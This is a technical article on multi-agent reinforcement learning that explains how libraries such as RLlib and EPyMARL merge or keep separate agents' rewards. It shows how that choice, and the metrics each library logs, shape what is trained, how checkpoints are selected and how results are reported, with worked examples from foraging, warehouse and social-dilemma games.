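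That does not hold in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two gradients have opposite signs. Both players have the same reason to defect, so the shared policy still defects. Sharing a policy without identifiers averages what is good for each agent in its own role. The reward has to change for an agent's update to account for how its action affects the others.

### What the policy can observe

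Neither SuperSuit nor RLlib adds an agent's identity to the observations a shared policy receives unless the user sets this up. SuperSuit's `agent_indicator_v0` wrapper does so, according to PettingZoo's *Supersuit Wrappers*, but the Waterworld tutorial does not use it. In RLlib, the user can add an identifier in the environment or through the setting that extends observations.

An observation can reveal which agent it belongs to even without an identifier. If A and B could each see their own solo reward, or always started on different sides of a map, the policy could learn to treat them differently. Whether it does also depends on training. If the network initially makes little use of the identifier, the policy may learn to cooperate in both roles. Once it nearly always cooperates, B rarely tries acting alone, so the policy is slow to discover that doing so earns B 5 more points. Separate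 policies avoid this, but each learns from half as much data.

The indicator's `type_only` option also marks an agent's type, but not its number. The policy still can't distinguish agents of the same type, so training averages their interests with each other but keeps them separate from those of other types. Mapping each type to its own policy in RLlib has much the same effect.

The policy mapping leaves every reward with the agent that earned it. Together with the observations, it determines which agents' interests the network has to average, and the number of agents in each role sets the weights. Suppose three more agents like B join the game, cooperation requires all five agents, and each still earns 50 from it. With one policy and no identifiers, A gains 15p⁴ from cooperating, because the other four must also agree, and the four agents like B lose 5p⁴ each. The total is −5p⁴, so training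 lowers p and the policy learns to refuse, which leaves A with 35, whereas in the two-agent game it learned to cooperate at B's expense.

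## Training libraries that merge rewards before learning

RLlib adds agents' rewards together only if a user groups the agents. EPyMARL, a training library from the University of Edinburgh, adds them together by default before learning starts, which turns a game with individual rewards into one with a team reward. Users can turn this off.

EPyMARL (Extended PyMARL) builds on PyMARL, which ran only on SMAC, where the environment returns one reward for the whole team. In 2021, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues extended PyMARL to compare nine algorithms on 25 tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. Ten of the tasks came from two environments that return a list of rewards, one per agent: level-based foraging (the game from the first section) and RWARE, a simulated robot warehouse. The library's original guide, *The Extended PyMARL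 Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, covers these rewards in one sentence of its instructions for adding an environment: "In this cooperative framework, we sum these rewards together."

### What foraging and the warehouse pay each agent

The textbook's version of foraging gives 1 to every agent that helps collect an item. The published software instead splits each item's value according to the agents' levels. An agent that helps collect an item receives

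(item's level × agent's level) / (total level of the agents collecting it × total level of all items)

and the other agents receive 0. If the agents clear the whole grid, their rewards add up to 1. The game's README, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment*, describes the points in words as the item's level divided by the agent's contribution, which would favour weaker agents. The code in the same README multiplies by the agent's level, so stronger agents earn more.

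Suppose agent 1 has level 1, agent 2 has level 2, and the grid holds three items of levels 1, 2 and 3. For three possible events, the table shows the agents' rewards before and after EPyMARL merges them.

| Event | Own rewards (agent 1, agent 2) | Each agent after a sum | Each agent after a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 collects the level-2 item alone | (0, 0.333) | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Both collect the level-2 item | (0.111, 0.222) | 0.333 | 0.167 |
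| Both collect the level-3 item | (0.167, 0.333) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Agent 2 can collect the level-2 item without help. If agent 1 joins in, the team's total reward stays the same, but 0.111 of it moves from agent 2 to agent 1. When each agent trains on its own reward, agent 1 therefore has a reason to join in, and agent 2 has a reason to finish before agent 1 arrives. After the rewards are merged, the first two rows give the same reward, and agent 1 does better to walk to the level-1 item, which adds 0.167 to the total.

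In Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), robots carry requested shelves to a goal and then return them to empty locations. The robot that delivers a shelf receives a reward of 1, according to the environment's PyPI page. If the first of four robots makes a delivery, the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) before merging. Summing them and giving each robot the total changes them to (1, 1, 1, 1).

Robots in the warehouse task can gain at each other's expense, though the conflict is milder than in Clean Up. Two robots can head for the same shelf, and only one of them is rewarded for it. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) reports a version of this during training, when a robot that learned early could make all the deliveries itself and leave the slower robots with little to learn from. Robots can also block each other in the corridors.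 The Edinburgh group's introduction to the two games, *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, nevertheless describes the warehouse as a task in which no agent can benefit at another's expense. If that were strictly true, merging rewards would change very little, since the cross-terms would average out to zero.

### The switch in version 2.0

The first version of EPyMARL could not train on individual rewards, even with algorithms that could in theory use them. The second version, announced in *EPyMARL 2.0*, adds two settings. `common_reward`, which is True by default, controls whether the library merges the rewards. `reward_scalarisation` sets whether it merges them by "sum" (the default) or "mean", and has no effect when `common_reward` is False. To train on individual rewards, a user adds `common_reward=False` to the command.

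The maintainers kept the merge as the default to preserve compatibility with earlier experiments, which is a good reason. If they had changed it, old commands would have trained a different objective without raising an error, and comparing the new scores with the 2021 tables would have been misleading.

Merging rewards by default causes problems for people who bring a new game to the library. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a shared PPO policy learns to defect under RLlib's default settings, but under EPyMARL's defaults it trains on the sum of the players' rewards and learns to cooperate. Both runs use the same game and nominally the same algorithm (EPyMARL calls it IPPO), and neither user has changed a reward setting.

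PyMARL always used one network for all agents, while EPyMARL offers either a shared network (`rnn`) or separate networks (`rnn_ns`). The configuration in the original guide for IA2C, an independent actor-critic method, uses the shared network and adds each agent's index to its observation. Neither choice affects how rewards are merged, so a user who picks separate networks hoping for self-interested agents still trains them all on the team's reward.

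### When sum and mean differ

The mean is the sum divided by the number of agents, n, so the same policy maximizes both. The reward part of the gradient is n times larger with the sum. Whether this affects training depends on which other quantities in the code stay fixed when the reward is scaled.

The entropy bonus does. Many policy-gradient methods add this small extra term, which pays the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out so that it continues to explore. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and the better one earns the team 0.02 more. That is roughly what a team loses by collecting an item worth 0.333 six steps late when γ is 0.99. If c is the weight of the bonus and p is the probability of the better action, training settles where

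p / (1 − p) = exp(gain / c)

The IA2C configuration sets c to 0.01. With the sum, the gain is 0.02 and the agent takes the better action 88 per cent of the time. With the mean, the gain is 0.01 and the probability is 73 per cent for two agents, falling to 0.005 and 62 per cent for four. So with an entropy bonus and unscaled rewards, the sum and the mean lead to somewhat different policies.

That calculation applies only when the rewards reach the learner unchanged, and often they don't. The same IA2C configuration switches on reward standardisation, which rescales rewards by their standard deviation and so removes the factor of n. Normalising the advantages, as Stable-Baselines3 does for PPO, also removes it from the policy update. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the weights don't move n times as far even without rescaling.

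The remaining effect is mostly on the balance between the parts of the loss. The value network's error is squared, so multiplying the rewards by n multiplies the value part by about n² but the policy part only by n. If both parts share one limit on gradient size, the value part can make up most of the clipped gradient. Christianos and colleagues, for example, cap gradients at 0.5 in their experiments. This is unlikely to matter much with two agents, but it could with 30, and a learning rate tuned on a small team may then fail on a large one for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

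The mean is a better choice than the sum in two situations. The first is a game that already gives every agent the team's reward, such as the common-reward variant of foraging, where summing would multiply that reward by n. The second is an experiment that compares individual with team reward. When agent 2 collects the level-2 item alone, the two agents' rewards total 0.333 with individual reward, 0.333 with the mean and 0.667 with the sum. Turning on `common_reward` with the sum in place therefore doubles the total reward as well as changing whose reward each agent gets.

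### Why some algorithms need a single reward

*EPyMARL 2.0* sorts the library's algorithms into two groups. Independent Q-learning, IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C, MAPPO and a newer method called PAC accept individual or common rewards. VDN, QMIX and COMA accept only common rewards. (MADDPG, which was in the 2021 comparison, is in neither group.)

The difference comes down to how many predictions the algorithm checks against the reward. Independent Q-learning keeps one value per agent, which estimates the return after that agent's action. Each value has its own target, and the target can contain any reward the programmer puts there. VDN also has one value per agent, but it only ever checks their sum:

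Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ should equal r + γ × (the best such sum in the next step)

There is one equation per step, so there is room for one r.

Suppose agent 2 collects the level-2 item alone on the last step of an episode while agent 1 stands idle, and both values are currently 0.1.

| Method | What it compares with the reward | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, own rewards | 0.1 with 0, and 0.1 with 0.333 | falls | rises |
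| Independent Q-learning, summed reward | 0.1 with 0.333, twice | rises | rises |
| VDN, summed reward | 0.2 with 0.333 | rises | rises equally |

VDN mistakenly raises the value of standing idle, as the team reward did for marine 3 in SMAC. Fitting Q₁ to agent 1's reward and Q₂ to agent 2's would avoid this, but the algorithm would then be independent Q-learning, with no joint value to decompose. QMIX combines the values with a small network instead of a plain sum, and it needs a single reward for the same reason.

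COMA is different because its restriction comes from EPyMARL's implementation. COMA trains a critic, a network that predicts the return from the full state and everyone's actions. To judge agent 1's action, COMA uses the critic to predict the return for each action agent 1 could have taken, keeping the teammates' actions fixed. It averages these predictions, weighted by the probabilities agent 1's policy gives the actions, and subtracts the average from the prediction for the action agent 1 took. This procedure doesn't require the return to be the team's. CleanMARL, a library of single-file implementations, allows COMA to train on individual rewards in foraging, as its *Counterfactual Multi-Agent* explains.

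The choice of reward changes what COMA's advantage measures. Suppose agent 1 stands next to the level-2 item while agent 2 collects it, and agent 1 joins in half the time. A critic for the team's reward predicts 0.333 whether or not agent 1 joins, so joining has an advantage of 0. A critic for agent 1's own reward predicts 0.111 for joining and 0 for idling, so joining has an advantage of +0.056. Training on its own reward therefore pushes agent 1 to join and take a share, even though its help adds nothing to the team's reward.

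MAPPO and MAA2C both use a "centralised" critic, which sees the whole state during training. The term describes only the critic's input and doesn't imply a team objective. The example command in *EPyMARL 2.0* runs MAPPO on foraging with `common_reward=False`, so the critic uses the whole state to estimate each agent's own return, and the training is selfish in the sense used here.

This can confound comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a user turns off the merge in foraging, trains MAPPO, and wants QMIX as a baseline. QMIX can't run on unmerged rewards, so the user turns the merge back on for QMIX alone. The two runs then differ in both algorithm and objective, and no statistical test on their scores can separate the two effects. The user can fix this with one more run that trains MAPPO on the merged reward.

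EPyMARL's default happens to prevent this mistake, because every algorithm gets the same summed reward. I think this is a better argument for the default than backward compatibility, at least in a library meant mainly for comparing algorithms.

### One warehouse, two published objectives

The Edinburgh group has published results for both shared and individual rewards in the same two environments, foraging and the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues describe all 25 tasks in their 2021 benchmark as fully cooperative, with identical rewards for all agents. A year earlier, Christianos and colleagues had trained agents on individual rewards in both environments.

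The SEAC method shares experience between agents without merging their rewards. Each agent has its own network and learns from its teammates' steps as well as its own. When agent 1's network learns from a step that agent 2 took, it uses agent 2's observation, action and reward, with a correction because agent 1 might have acted differently. Agent 1 therefore learns which actions would have brought reward in agent 2's place. No agent gets credit for a reward earned by another agent's action, so the update has none of the team update's cross-terms.

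Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with an independent actor-critic that had separate networks and with one that used a single network for all agents. Both baselines also trained on individual rewards. QMIX and ROMA, another method for cooperative teams, could not, so for these two the researchers changed the environments to return the sum. The resulting table of scores mixes two objectives:

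| Task | Separate networks, own rewards | One network, own rewards | SEAC, own rewards | QMIX, summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 10 × 11, four robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 20, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8, two agents who must always collect together | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

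The warehouse scores are deliveries per episode, and the foraging scores are the fraction of items collected. QMIX does well only in the last row, which is also the only task here where the two objectives agree. When both agents must take part in every collection, each agent's reward is a fixed share of the total, so raising one raises the other. A reader could easily conclude that the summed reward caused QMIX's poor scores on the other tasks.

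The summed reward probably isn't why QMIX does badly in the warehouses. Christianos and colleagues tried the independent actor-critic on the summed reward in the easiest warehouse, and it still learned. The 2021 benchmark is stronger evidence, because every algorithm in it trained on the sum. In the two warehouses above, QMIX scored 0.30 and 0.06, while IA2C scored 26.34 and 6.54. QMIX also did well on the small foraging grid with forced cooperation (0.96) and badly on the large ones (0.09 to 0.25). The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Papoudakis and colleagues gave IA2C ten times as many steps of experience to make up for its inability to reuse old data, but the pattern is the same with the reward held constant. They think that value decomposition, the approach QMIX uses, needs more frequent rewards than the warehouse provides.

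A single actor-critic network made more deliveries on individual rewards in the 2020 paper than on summed rewards in the 2021 paper, with 36.79 against 26.34 in the smaller warehouse and 9.53 against 6.54 in the larger one. These differences can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the 2021 network also received each robot's index, and the two papers differ in their settings and in their methods for choosing which network to score. MAPPO, trained on the summed reward, made 49.42 deliveries in the smaller warehouse and 27.00 in the larger one, more than any method in the 2020 table. Measuring the effect of the reward would require experiments that change nothing else.

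### What other libraries do

The table lists other software that merges rewards, or that can, next to the two versions of EPyMARL.

| Software | What happens to individual rewards | Setting | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPyMARL, 2021 version | always merged | none | sum |
| EPyMARL 2.0 | merged by default | `common_reward`, `reward_scalarisation` | sum by default, or mean |
| CleanMARL, COMA script for foraging | kept separate | `reward_aggr` | sum or mean if the user asks |
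| MOMAland, `CentraliseAgent` wrapper | always merged | choosing the wrapper | sum |

In CleanMARL, setting `reward_aggr` to None keeps the list of individual rewards as it is. The developers wrote the foraging script to see whether COMA could learn the game at all, after it scored between 0.08 and 0.61 on the summed reward in the 2021 benchmark. The script also changes how COMA treats episodes that run out of time, so if this version succeeds where the ordinary one fails, the individual rewards may not be the reason.

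MOMAland is the Farama Foundation's library for games in which each agent has several objectives, such as speed and safety, and receives a separate reward for each one at every step. The wrapper in Farama Foundation's *Source code for momaland.utils.parallel_wrappers* turns all the agents into one central agent, much as grouping does in RLlib. It adds up the agents' rewards separately for each objective, so the central agent receives one total for speed and another for safety, but not each agent's share of them.

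Two other libraries support both groups of algorithms, so their users can encounter the problem described above. *BenchMARL* (2023) includes VDN and QMIX alongside IPPO, MAPPO and independent Q-learning, and its tasks differ in whether agents share a reward. Weight sharing is optional for all of its algorithms. BenchMARL keeps settings such as the learning rate the same across a comparison where possible, but the algorithms may still be trained on different objectives.

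The other is InstaDeep's *Mava*, which has IPPO, MAPPO, independent Q-learning and QMIX. It runs both foraging and the warehouse, each in its original form and in a faster version written in JAX. InstaDeep's JAX warehouse gives all robots a single shared reward equal to the number of shelves delivered in that step, according to InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment*. The original rewards only the robot that made the delivery. The JAX version also ends the episode when two robots collide, whereas the original lets one of them through. InstaDeep's JAX foraging, by contrast, still bases an agent's points on its own level, as *Level-Based Foraging Environment* describes. Mava puts its own wrappers around these games, so a user has to read the wrapper to find out which reward reaches the network.

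EPyMARL's merging of rewards has also affected how researchers describe the games. The *lb-foraging* repository on GitHub describes foraging as a mixed cooperative-competitive game, in which agents must weigh small items they can take alone against larger ones they must share. But Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) list foraging and the warehouse among their fully cooperative benchmarks in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*. They built their library, PyMARLzoo+, on EPyMARL and define every task as having one shared reward function.

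Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that researchers have tuned their algorithms too closely to SMAC and a football game. They found that several methods with top results there did worse than standard ones on other cooperative tasks. They wanted more varied tests, so their eight benchmarks add kitchens, mazes, pressure plates and box pushing. Foraging could also have added a conflict of interest, since the original environment returns the individual rewards that create one.

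## What the reported score measures and what was trained

When RLlib trains on a game with individual rewards, the main number in its log is the total reward of all agents, which no agent is trained to increase. In the Ray forum thread *Any other metric other than "episode_reward_mean"*, the user amohazab mistook that number for the training objective. The user was simulating an auction and wanted to find its Nash equilibrium, in which no bidder gains by changing strategy alone, so maximising the total seemed wrong. A reply explained that `episode_reward_mean` is "just a summary statistic" and that RLlib optimises each agent on its own returns.

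The user then asked why the total kept rising if nothing was maximising it. Selfish training can raise the total as a side effect. In the earlier RLlib example, where the agents earn 35 and 55 alone or 50 each together, training a shared policy on individual rewards raises the total from 92.5 (at p = 0.5) to 100. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of training lowers the total from 4.5 to 2. A rising total is therefore compatible with training on either individual or team rewards. A steady fall is stronger evidence of selfish training, because training on the team's reward should not cause one.

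### What the logs count

The metric `episode_reward_mean` is now called `episode_return_mean`. In *Unable to get 'episode_reward_mean'*, Abid_Ali reports that a script using the old name stopped with an error in Ray 2.40. Ray's documentation defines an episode's return as the sum of all the agents' returns. Replies to JeanT in *Meaning of episode_reward_mean* describe the old metric the same way and add that it is undiscounted.

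According to Ray's source code, RLlib also logs two breakdowns of the total. `agent_episode_returns_mean` gives each agent's return, and `module_episode_returns_mean` gives, for each policy, the summed returns of all the agents it controls. If one policy controls every agent, this sum equals the overall total. The sum is easy to mistake for the policy's objective, but they are different. `episode_return_min` can also mislead, since it is the lowest total among recent episodes, not the return of the worst-off agent.

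Other software and benchmarks report different quantities:

| Software or benchmark | Main reported number | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| RLlib, agents not grouped | sum of all agents' returns | each agent's own entry |
| PettingZoo's Waterworld tutorial | average over agents | each agent's own, at the default ratio |
| EPyMARL, individual rewards | each agent's return, and the total | each agent's own |
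| EPyMARL, common reward | return computed from the merged reward | merged reward |
| SMAC | usually the percentage of battles won | team reward for damage, kills and victory |
| Melting Pot scenarios | average return of the focal players | depends on the entry |

PettingZoo's Waterworld script prints each pursuer's reward and then an "Avg reward", which is the sum of those rewards divided by the number of pursuers. The script doesn't divide by the number of games, so a ten-game evaluation with five pursuers prints twice the team's average total per game. PettingZoo's function for measuring how well random actions do reports the team's total per game. A user who compared the two numbers directly could conclude that a policy no better than random scored twice as much as random actions. According to its documentation, the function is unsuitable for zero-sum games because it sums rewards over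 agents.

In EPyMARL, the metric's name shows whether agents were trained on common or individual rewards. According to *EPyMARL 2.0*, `test_return_mean` is the return from common rewards and `test_total_return_mean` is the sum of individual rewards. If a paper labels both axes "return", readers can't tell from the label which rewards were used. The two metrics are on the same scale only if EPyMARL sums the individual rewards to get the common reward. If it takes their mean instead, two agents that clear a foraging grid score 0.5 under common reward and a total of 1 under individual reward.

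SMAC's win rate also differs from the training reward, but both are measured for the whole team, so the agents clearly learned from the team's reward.

### Equal totals, different objectives

Suppose two agents in level-based foraging have levels 1 and 2, and the grid holds one item of each level. Agent 1 starts beside the level-2 item, on the side facing the level-1 item, and agent 2 is a few steps away. As before, agents that collect an item together split its value by level.

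In run A, each agent trains on its own reward. Agent 1 earns the most by waiting for agent 2, helping collect the level-2 item, and then reaching the level-1 item first. In run B, both agents train on the summed reward. Waiting would only delay the second item, so agent 1 leaves at once and each agent collects one item.

| Run | Trained on | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
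| A | own reward | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | summed reward | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total and the average are the same in both runs. Run B finishes sooner, but an undiscounted return does not show this. The individual returns differ, but EPyMARL would log only the common return for run B. To compare how returns are distributed across agents, a researcher has to record the environment's rewards before the library merges them.

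In RLlib, the logged total can also depend on how the programmer implements the team reward. If the programmer writes the team's total into both agents' entries, RLlib adds the two copies and logs 2 for run B. If both entries hold the average, or if the programmer groups the agents, RLlib logs 1. A reader who compared the 2 with run A's 1 could wrongly conclude that cooperative training had doubled performance, even though both runs collected the same items.

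Much more unequal splits occur in practice. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents trained for collective reward in Clean Up and in a harvesting game. They earned more in total, but their individual returns were very unequal. In Clean Up, across all the hyperparameters tried, no solution with a total above 20 gave every agent a return above 0. This is consistent with the objective, because agents that only clean still help the team. The total alone would not show that some players had earned nothing.

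### Choosing the best run by its total

Even if the total isn't used to update the weights, it can influence which weights a researcher keeps. The example in Ray's training guide picks the run with the highest `env_runners/episode_return_mean`, which in a multi-agent game is the run with the highest total, and loads its checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. In the code that accompanies the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, the search script ranks hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by average total return unless the user names another metric. EPyMARL's plotting script can show just the best configuration of each algorithm, and the example in *EPyMARL 2.0* selects that configuration by the total.

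The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher trains a shared policy on individual rewards and saves it at three points. The last column shows how much one agent would gain by always defecting while its partner kept the saved policy.

| Checkpoint | Probability of cooperating | Total return | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 3.38 | 0.31 |
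| End | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The total is highest at the start, so this rule keeps the untrained policy. If the researcher also uses the total to choose a learning rate, they will pick the slowest one, because it changes the agents' initial behavior the least. The published agents would then look more cooperative than training on their objective would normally make them. A user looking for the Nash equilibrium, as in the auction, would get the checkpoint furthest from it.

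The last column is a better test of selfish training than one agent's own return because it measures whether an agent could still gain by changing only its own behaviour. Each agent earns half the total return, so ranking checkpoints by one agent's return would give the same order as ranking them by the total.

Selection is limited to the policies that training produces. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), independent PPO agents settled on a poor strategy in some versions of a game. To check whether bad hyperparameters were the cause, the researchers ran five trials in each of these versions, took the settings from the trial with the highest combined reward, and trained again. The agents still learned the poor strategy. Combined reward was a sensible criterion for this check because it gave the agents the best chance of learning to cooperate.

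The choice of team criterion also affects which learner ranks first. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) ranks the same candidates by collective return and by Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' returns, so it is low if any agent gets very little. Both scores are the mean across tuning seeds minus the standard deviation. In Clean Up with three, five and seven agents, the top candidates under the two criteria were always different types of learner. The candidate with the best collective return had a Nash welfare near the bottom of the range. With three agents, the conflict appeared above about 800 apples, where some settings produced more apples but left some agents with few.

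A paper can correctly report that its agents trained on individual rewards even if researchers selected those agents by a team criterion. Melting Pot's developers, for example, tuned the 2022 selfish baselines partly for collective return. Readers need to know both the training reward and the selection rule.

### What surveys of papers recorded

The main evidence on reporting habits comes from *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* by Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022). They annotated 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning with neural networks, published between 2016 and April 2022. Thirty-seven of the papers used SMAC, and win rate was the metric for 83.3 per cent of the SMAC results. Thirty-three used particle environments such as Simple Spread.

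A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many left out how often the agents were evaluated or over how many episodes. Published scores for QMIX on one SMAC battle still differed after Gorsane and colleagues accounted for the game version, the training time and every other reported detail, which suggests that unreported details mattered.

Gorsane and colleagues recorded each paper's algorithms, environments and versions, metrics and evaluation procedure, but not whose reward the agents were trained on. The environment version sometimes helps identify the reward, since it distinguishes OpenAI's Simple Spread from PettingZoo's, but it does not show which `local_ratio` the researchers set.

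They propose reporting the return and any game-specific metric, and using 320 episodes to evaluate the best joint policy found during training. They note that only one return needs tracking when agents share a reward, which is right for SMAC. If researchers apply the protocol to agents with individual rewards and use the total as the single return, they select the best joint policy by a team criterion. The protocol also includes reporting all hyperparameters and framework details, so a paper that followed it fully would disclose a setting such as `common_reward`.

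*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022. SMAC was still the most common benchmark, and what the paper calls metric reporting fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 63 per cent in 2022. The paper reports nothing about reward assignment either.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters and Liu, 2026), a newer and broader audit, examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. It found 37 cases in which reporting rules could change the published success rates, costs or timings for the same runs. The audit's categories do not include whose reward an agent trained on. The paper proposes publishing the records of the runs together with the rules that turn them into scores. If those records include each agent's reward, other researchers can calculate the distribution of reward across agents.

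None of the three surveys recorded reward assignment, so nobody can say from them how often papers leave a reward default undisclosed.

### When "fully cooperative" is enough

The problem may be smaller than the number of defaults suggests. Many papers state that they study a fully cooperative problem, often by using the Dec-POMDP, a model in which all agents share one reward. A paper that states this and tests on SMAC has disclosed its objective. Papoudakis and colleagues also say their tasks are cooperative, so the way EPyMARL merges rewards matches what they say they studied.

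But readers can't always tell from the word "cooperative" which objective agents were trained on. Gorsane and colleagues restricted their survey's main sample to papers exclusively about cooperative learning, yet it includes the shared-experience paper by Christianos and colleagues, who openly trained their own method on individual rewards.

Most of the unclear cases involve an environment that returns individual rewards and a library that may merge them. "We trained IPPO on level-based foraging with EPyMARL" could describe either run A or run B. Such cases may have been rare in the leading cooperative papers of 2022, since Singh and colleagues describe foraging and the robot warehouse as underused. The opposite mistake is possible in RLlib, where researchers could call a PettingZoo game cooperative but train every agent on its own reward.

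Some projects already disclose part of this. *BenchMARL* lists each environment's reward type in a table, with "global" for SMACv2 and "independent" for Melting Pot. The particle environments are listed with shared, independent and global rewards because their tasks differ, so a reader also needs to know the specific task's reward type.

### The facts a reader needs

A paper can make its objective clear by stating:

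- the environment's version and every argument that affects rewards, including defaults such as `local_ratio=0.5`;
- any wrapper or library setting that sums, averages, copies or clips rewards, including agent grouping;
- whether each agent's update uses its own reward, the team's or a mixture, with the weights;
- which agents share a policy, and whether the policy can tell them apart;
- each agent's return in the environment's original rewards, and the metric used to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints.

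For run A, one sentence can report most of this: "We trained IPPO in EPyMARL 2.0 with `common_reward=False`, using one network with agent indices, and chose hyperparameters by mean total return." If the settings are unclear, a programmer can print the rewards just before the learner computes its advantages or value targets, at a step when only agent 1 has earned a reward. Rewards of (1, 0) mean the learner receives individual rewards, while (1, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) means earlier code has already merged them.

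## What changes when only the reward assignment changes

Most published results on individual and team reward come from experiments that also differ in other ways. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) changed the reward but kept the game and the algorithm the same. SocialJax is a suite of nine social dilemmas, mostly adapted from Melting Pot and rewritten in JAX for speed. In the main experiments, a single IPPO network controls every agent. The `shared_rewards` setting determines whether each agent receives its own reward or one reward for the whole group, typically the total.

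Guo and colleagues also counted something in each game that they took as a sign of cooperation:

| Game | Count | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | coins of the player's own colour | 100.83 | 164.07 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | apples left on the map | 0.91 | 23.68 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | apples left on the map | 1.71 | 17.57 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | apples left on the map | 1.42 | 17.75 |
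| Clean Up | river tiles cleaned | 9.28 | 109.54 |
| Coop Mining | gold mined | 298.21 | 521.56 |
| Mushrooms | mushrooms eaten that feed only the others | 4.07 | 19.55 |
| Gift Refinement | tokens received as gifts | 0.03 | 28.37 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "cooperate" tokens collected | 58.65 | 73.67 |

All nine counts are higher under team reward. In Clean Up, individually rewarded agents cleaned too few tiles for apples to grow, and their return was 0, compared with 970 under team reward. In Commons Harvest: Open, the return was 67 under individual reward and 420 under team reward.

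In Coins, a player earns 1 for any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The return is therefore the number of own-colour coins minus the number of other-colour coins. Under team reward, the return was 164, the same as the number of own-colour coins, so the players took almost no coins of the other's colour. Under individual reward, the return was 39 with 101 own-colour coins, which implies about 62 other-colour coins. The total was about 163 coins under both rewards, so the reward changed which coins the players took but hardly affected how many. Players trained on individual reward still preferred their own colour, perhaps because they can't lose 2 later from a coin they have already taken.

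Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a separate network for each agent and got essentially the same learning curves. Shared weights evidently don't prevent cooperation in Clean Up, even though Melting Pot's prosocial agents did badly there when copies of one agent filled all seven slots. Those agents had trained alongside other networks, whereas a shared network learns every role from the start.

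Some of the counts measure cooperation poorly. An agent that doesn't eat leaves the most apples on the map, but Guo and colleagues point out that this can lower the group's return. In Coop Mining, agents that exchanged part of their rewards mined less gold than selfish agents (204 against 298) but earned a much higher return. The same mismatch between count and return occurs in Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena. In these games, the returns are a useful check on the counts.

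### A different optimum and a noisier signal

A team reward adds cross-terms to the policy update. When a player in Clean Up cleans the river, the other six get more apples, so the cross-terms for cleaning are positive on average and change which behaviour training favours. Where agents can't affect each other's rewards, the cross-terms only add noise. If seven agents have independent rewards with equal variance, the total has seven times the variance of one agent's reward.

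Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on team reward with agents trained on individual reward and confirmed that individual and group interests conflict. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three team-trained agents were present. Once enough of them were cleaning, an individually trained agent earned more than they did. In Commons Harvest: Open, a single individually trained agent damaged everyone's harvest by eating the last apple in each patch.

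Both effects of team reward can occur in the same game. Guo and colleagues also trained IPPO with reward exchange, the scheme from Willis and colleagues in which agents keep part of their own reward and give away the rest. They describe each setting by a ratio, which is how much an agent gains when another agent earns 1, compared with earning 1 itself. A ratio of 0 is individual reward and a ratio of 1 is team reward. These were the returns:

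| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

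Reward exchange only redistributes reward, so the same behaviour earns the group the same total at every ratio. Differences within a row therefore come from what the agents learned to do. Switching from each agent's own reward to the group's sum would also make rewards larger, which can itself affect learning.

In Clean Up, some sharing is necessary, but full sharing earns little more than half as much as a ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment and lazy agents, the same problems that a team reward causes in SMAC. With seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means that each keeps 25 per cent of its reward and gives 12.5 per cent to each of the others. That 25 per cent is at the bottom of the 25 to 29 per cent range that Willis and colleagues estimated for Clean Up using separate networks. The two studies agree less well on Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues found that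 agents could keep 29 to 33 per cent, whereas in SocialJax's open version more sharing was still raising the return when each agent kept only 18 per cent.

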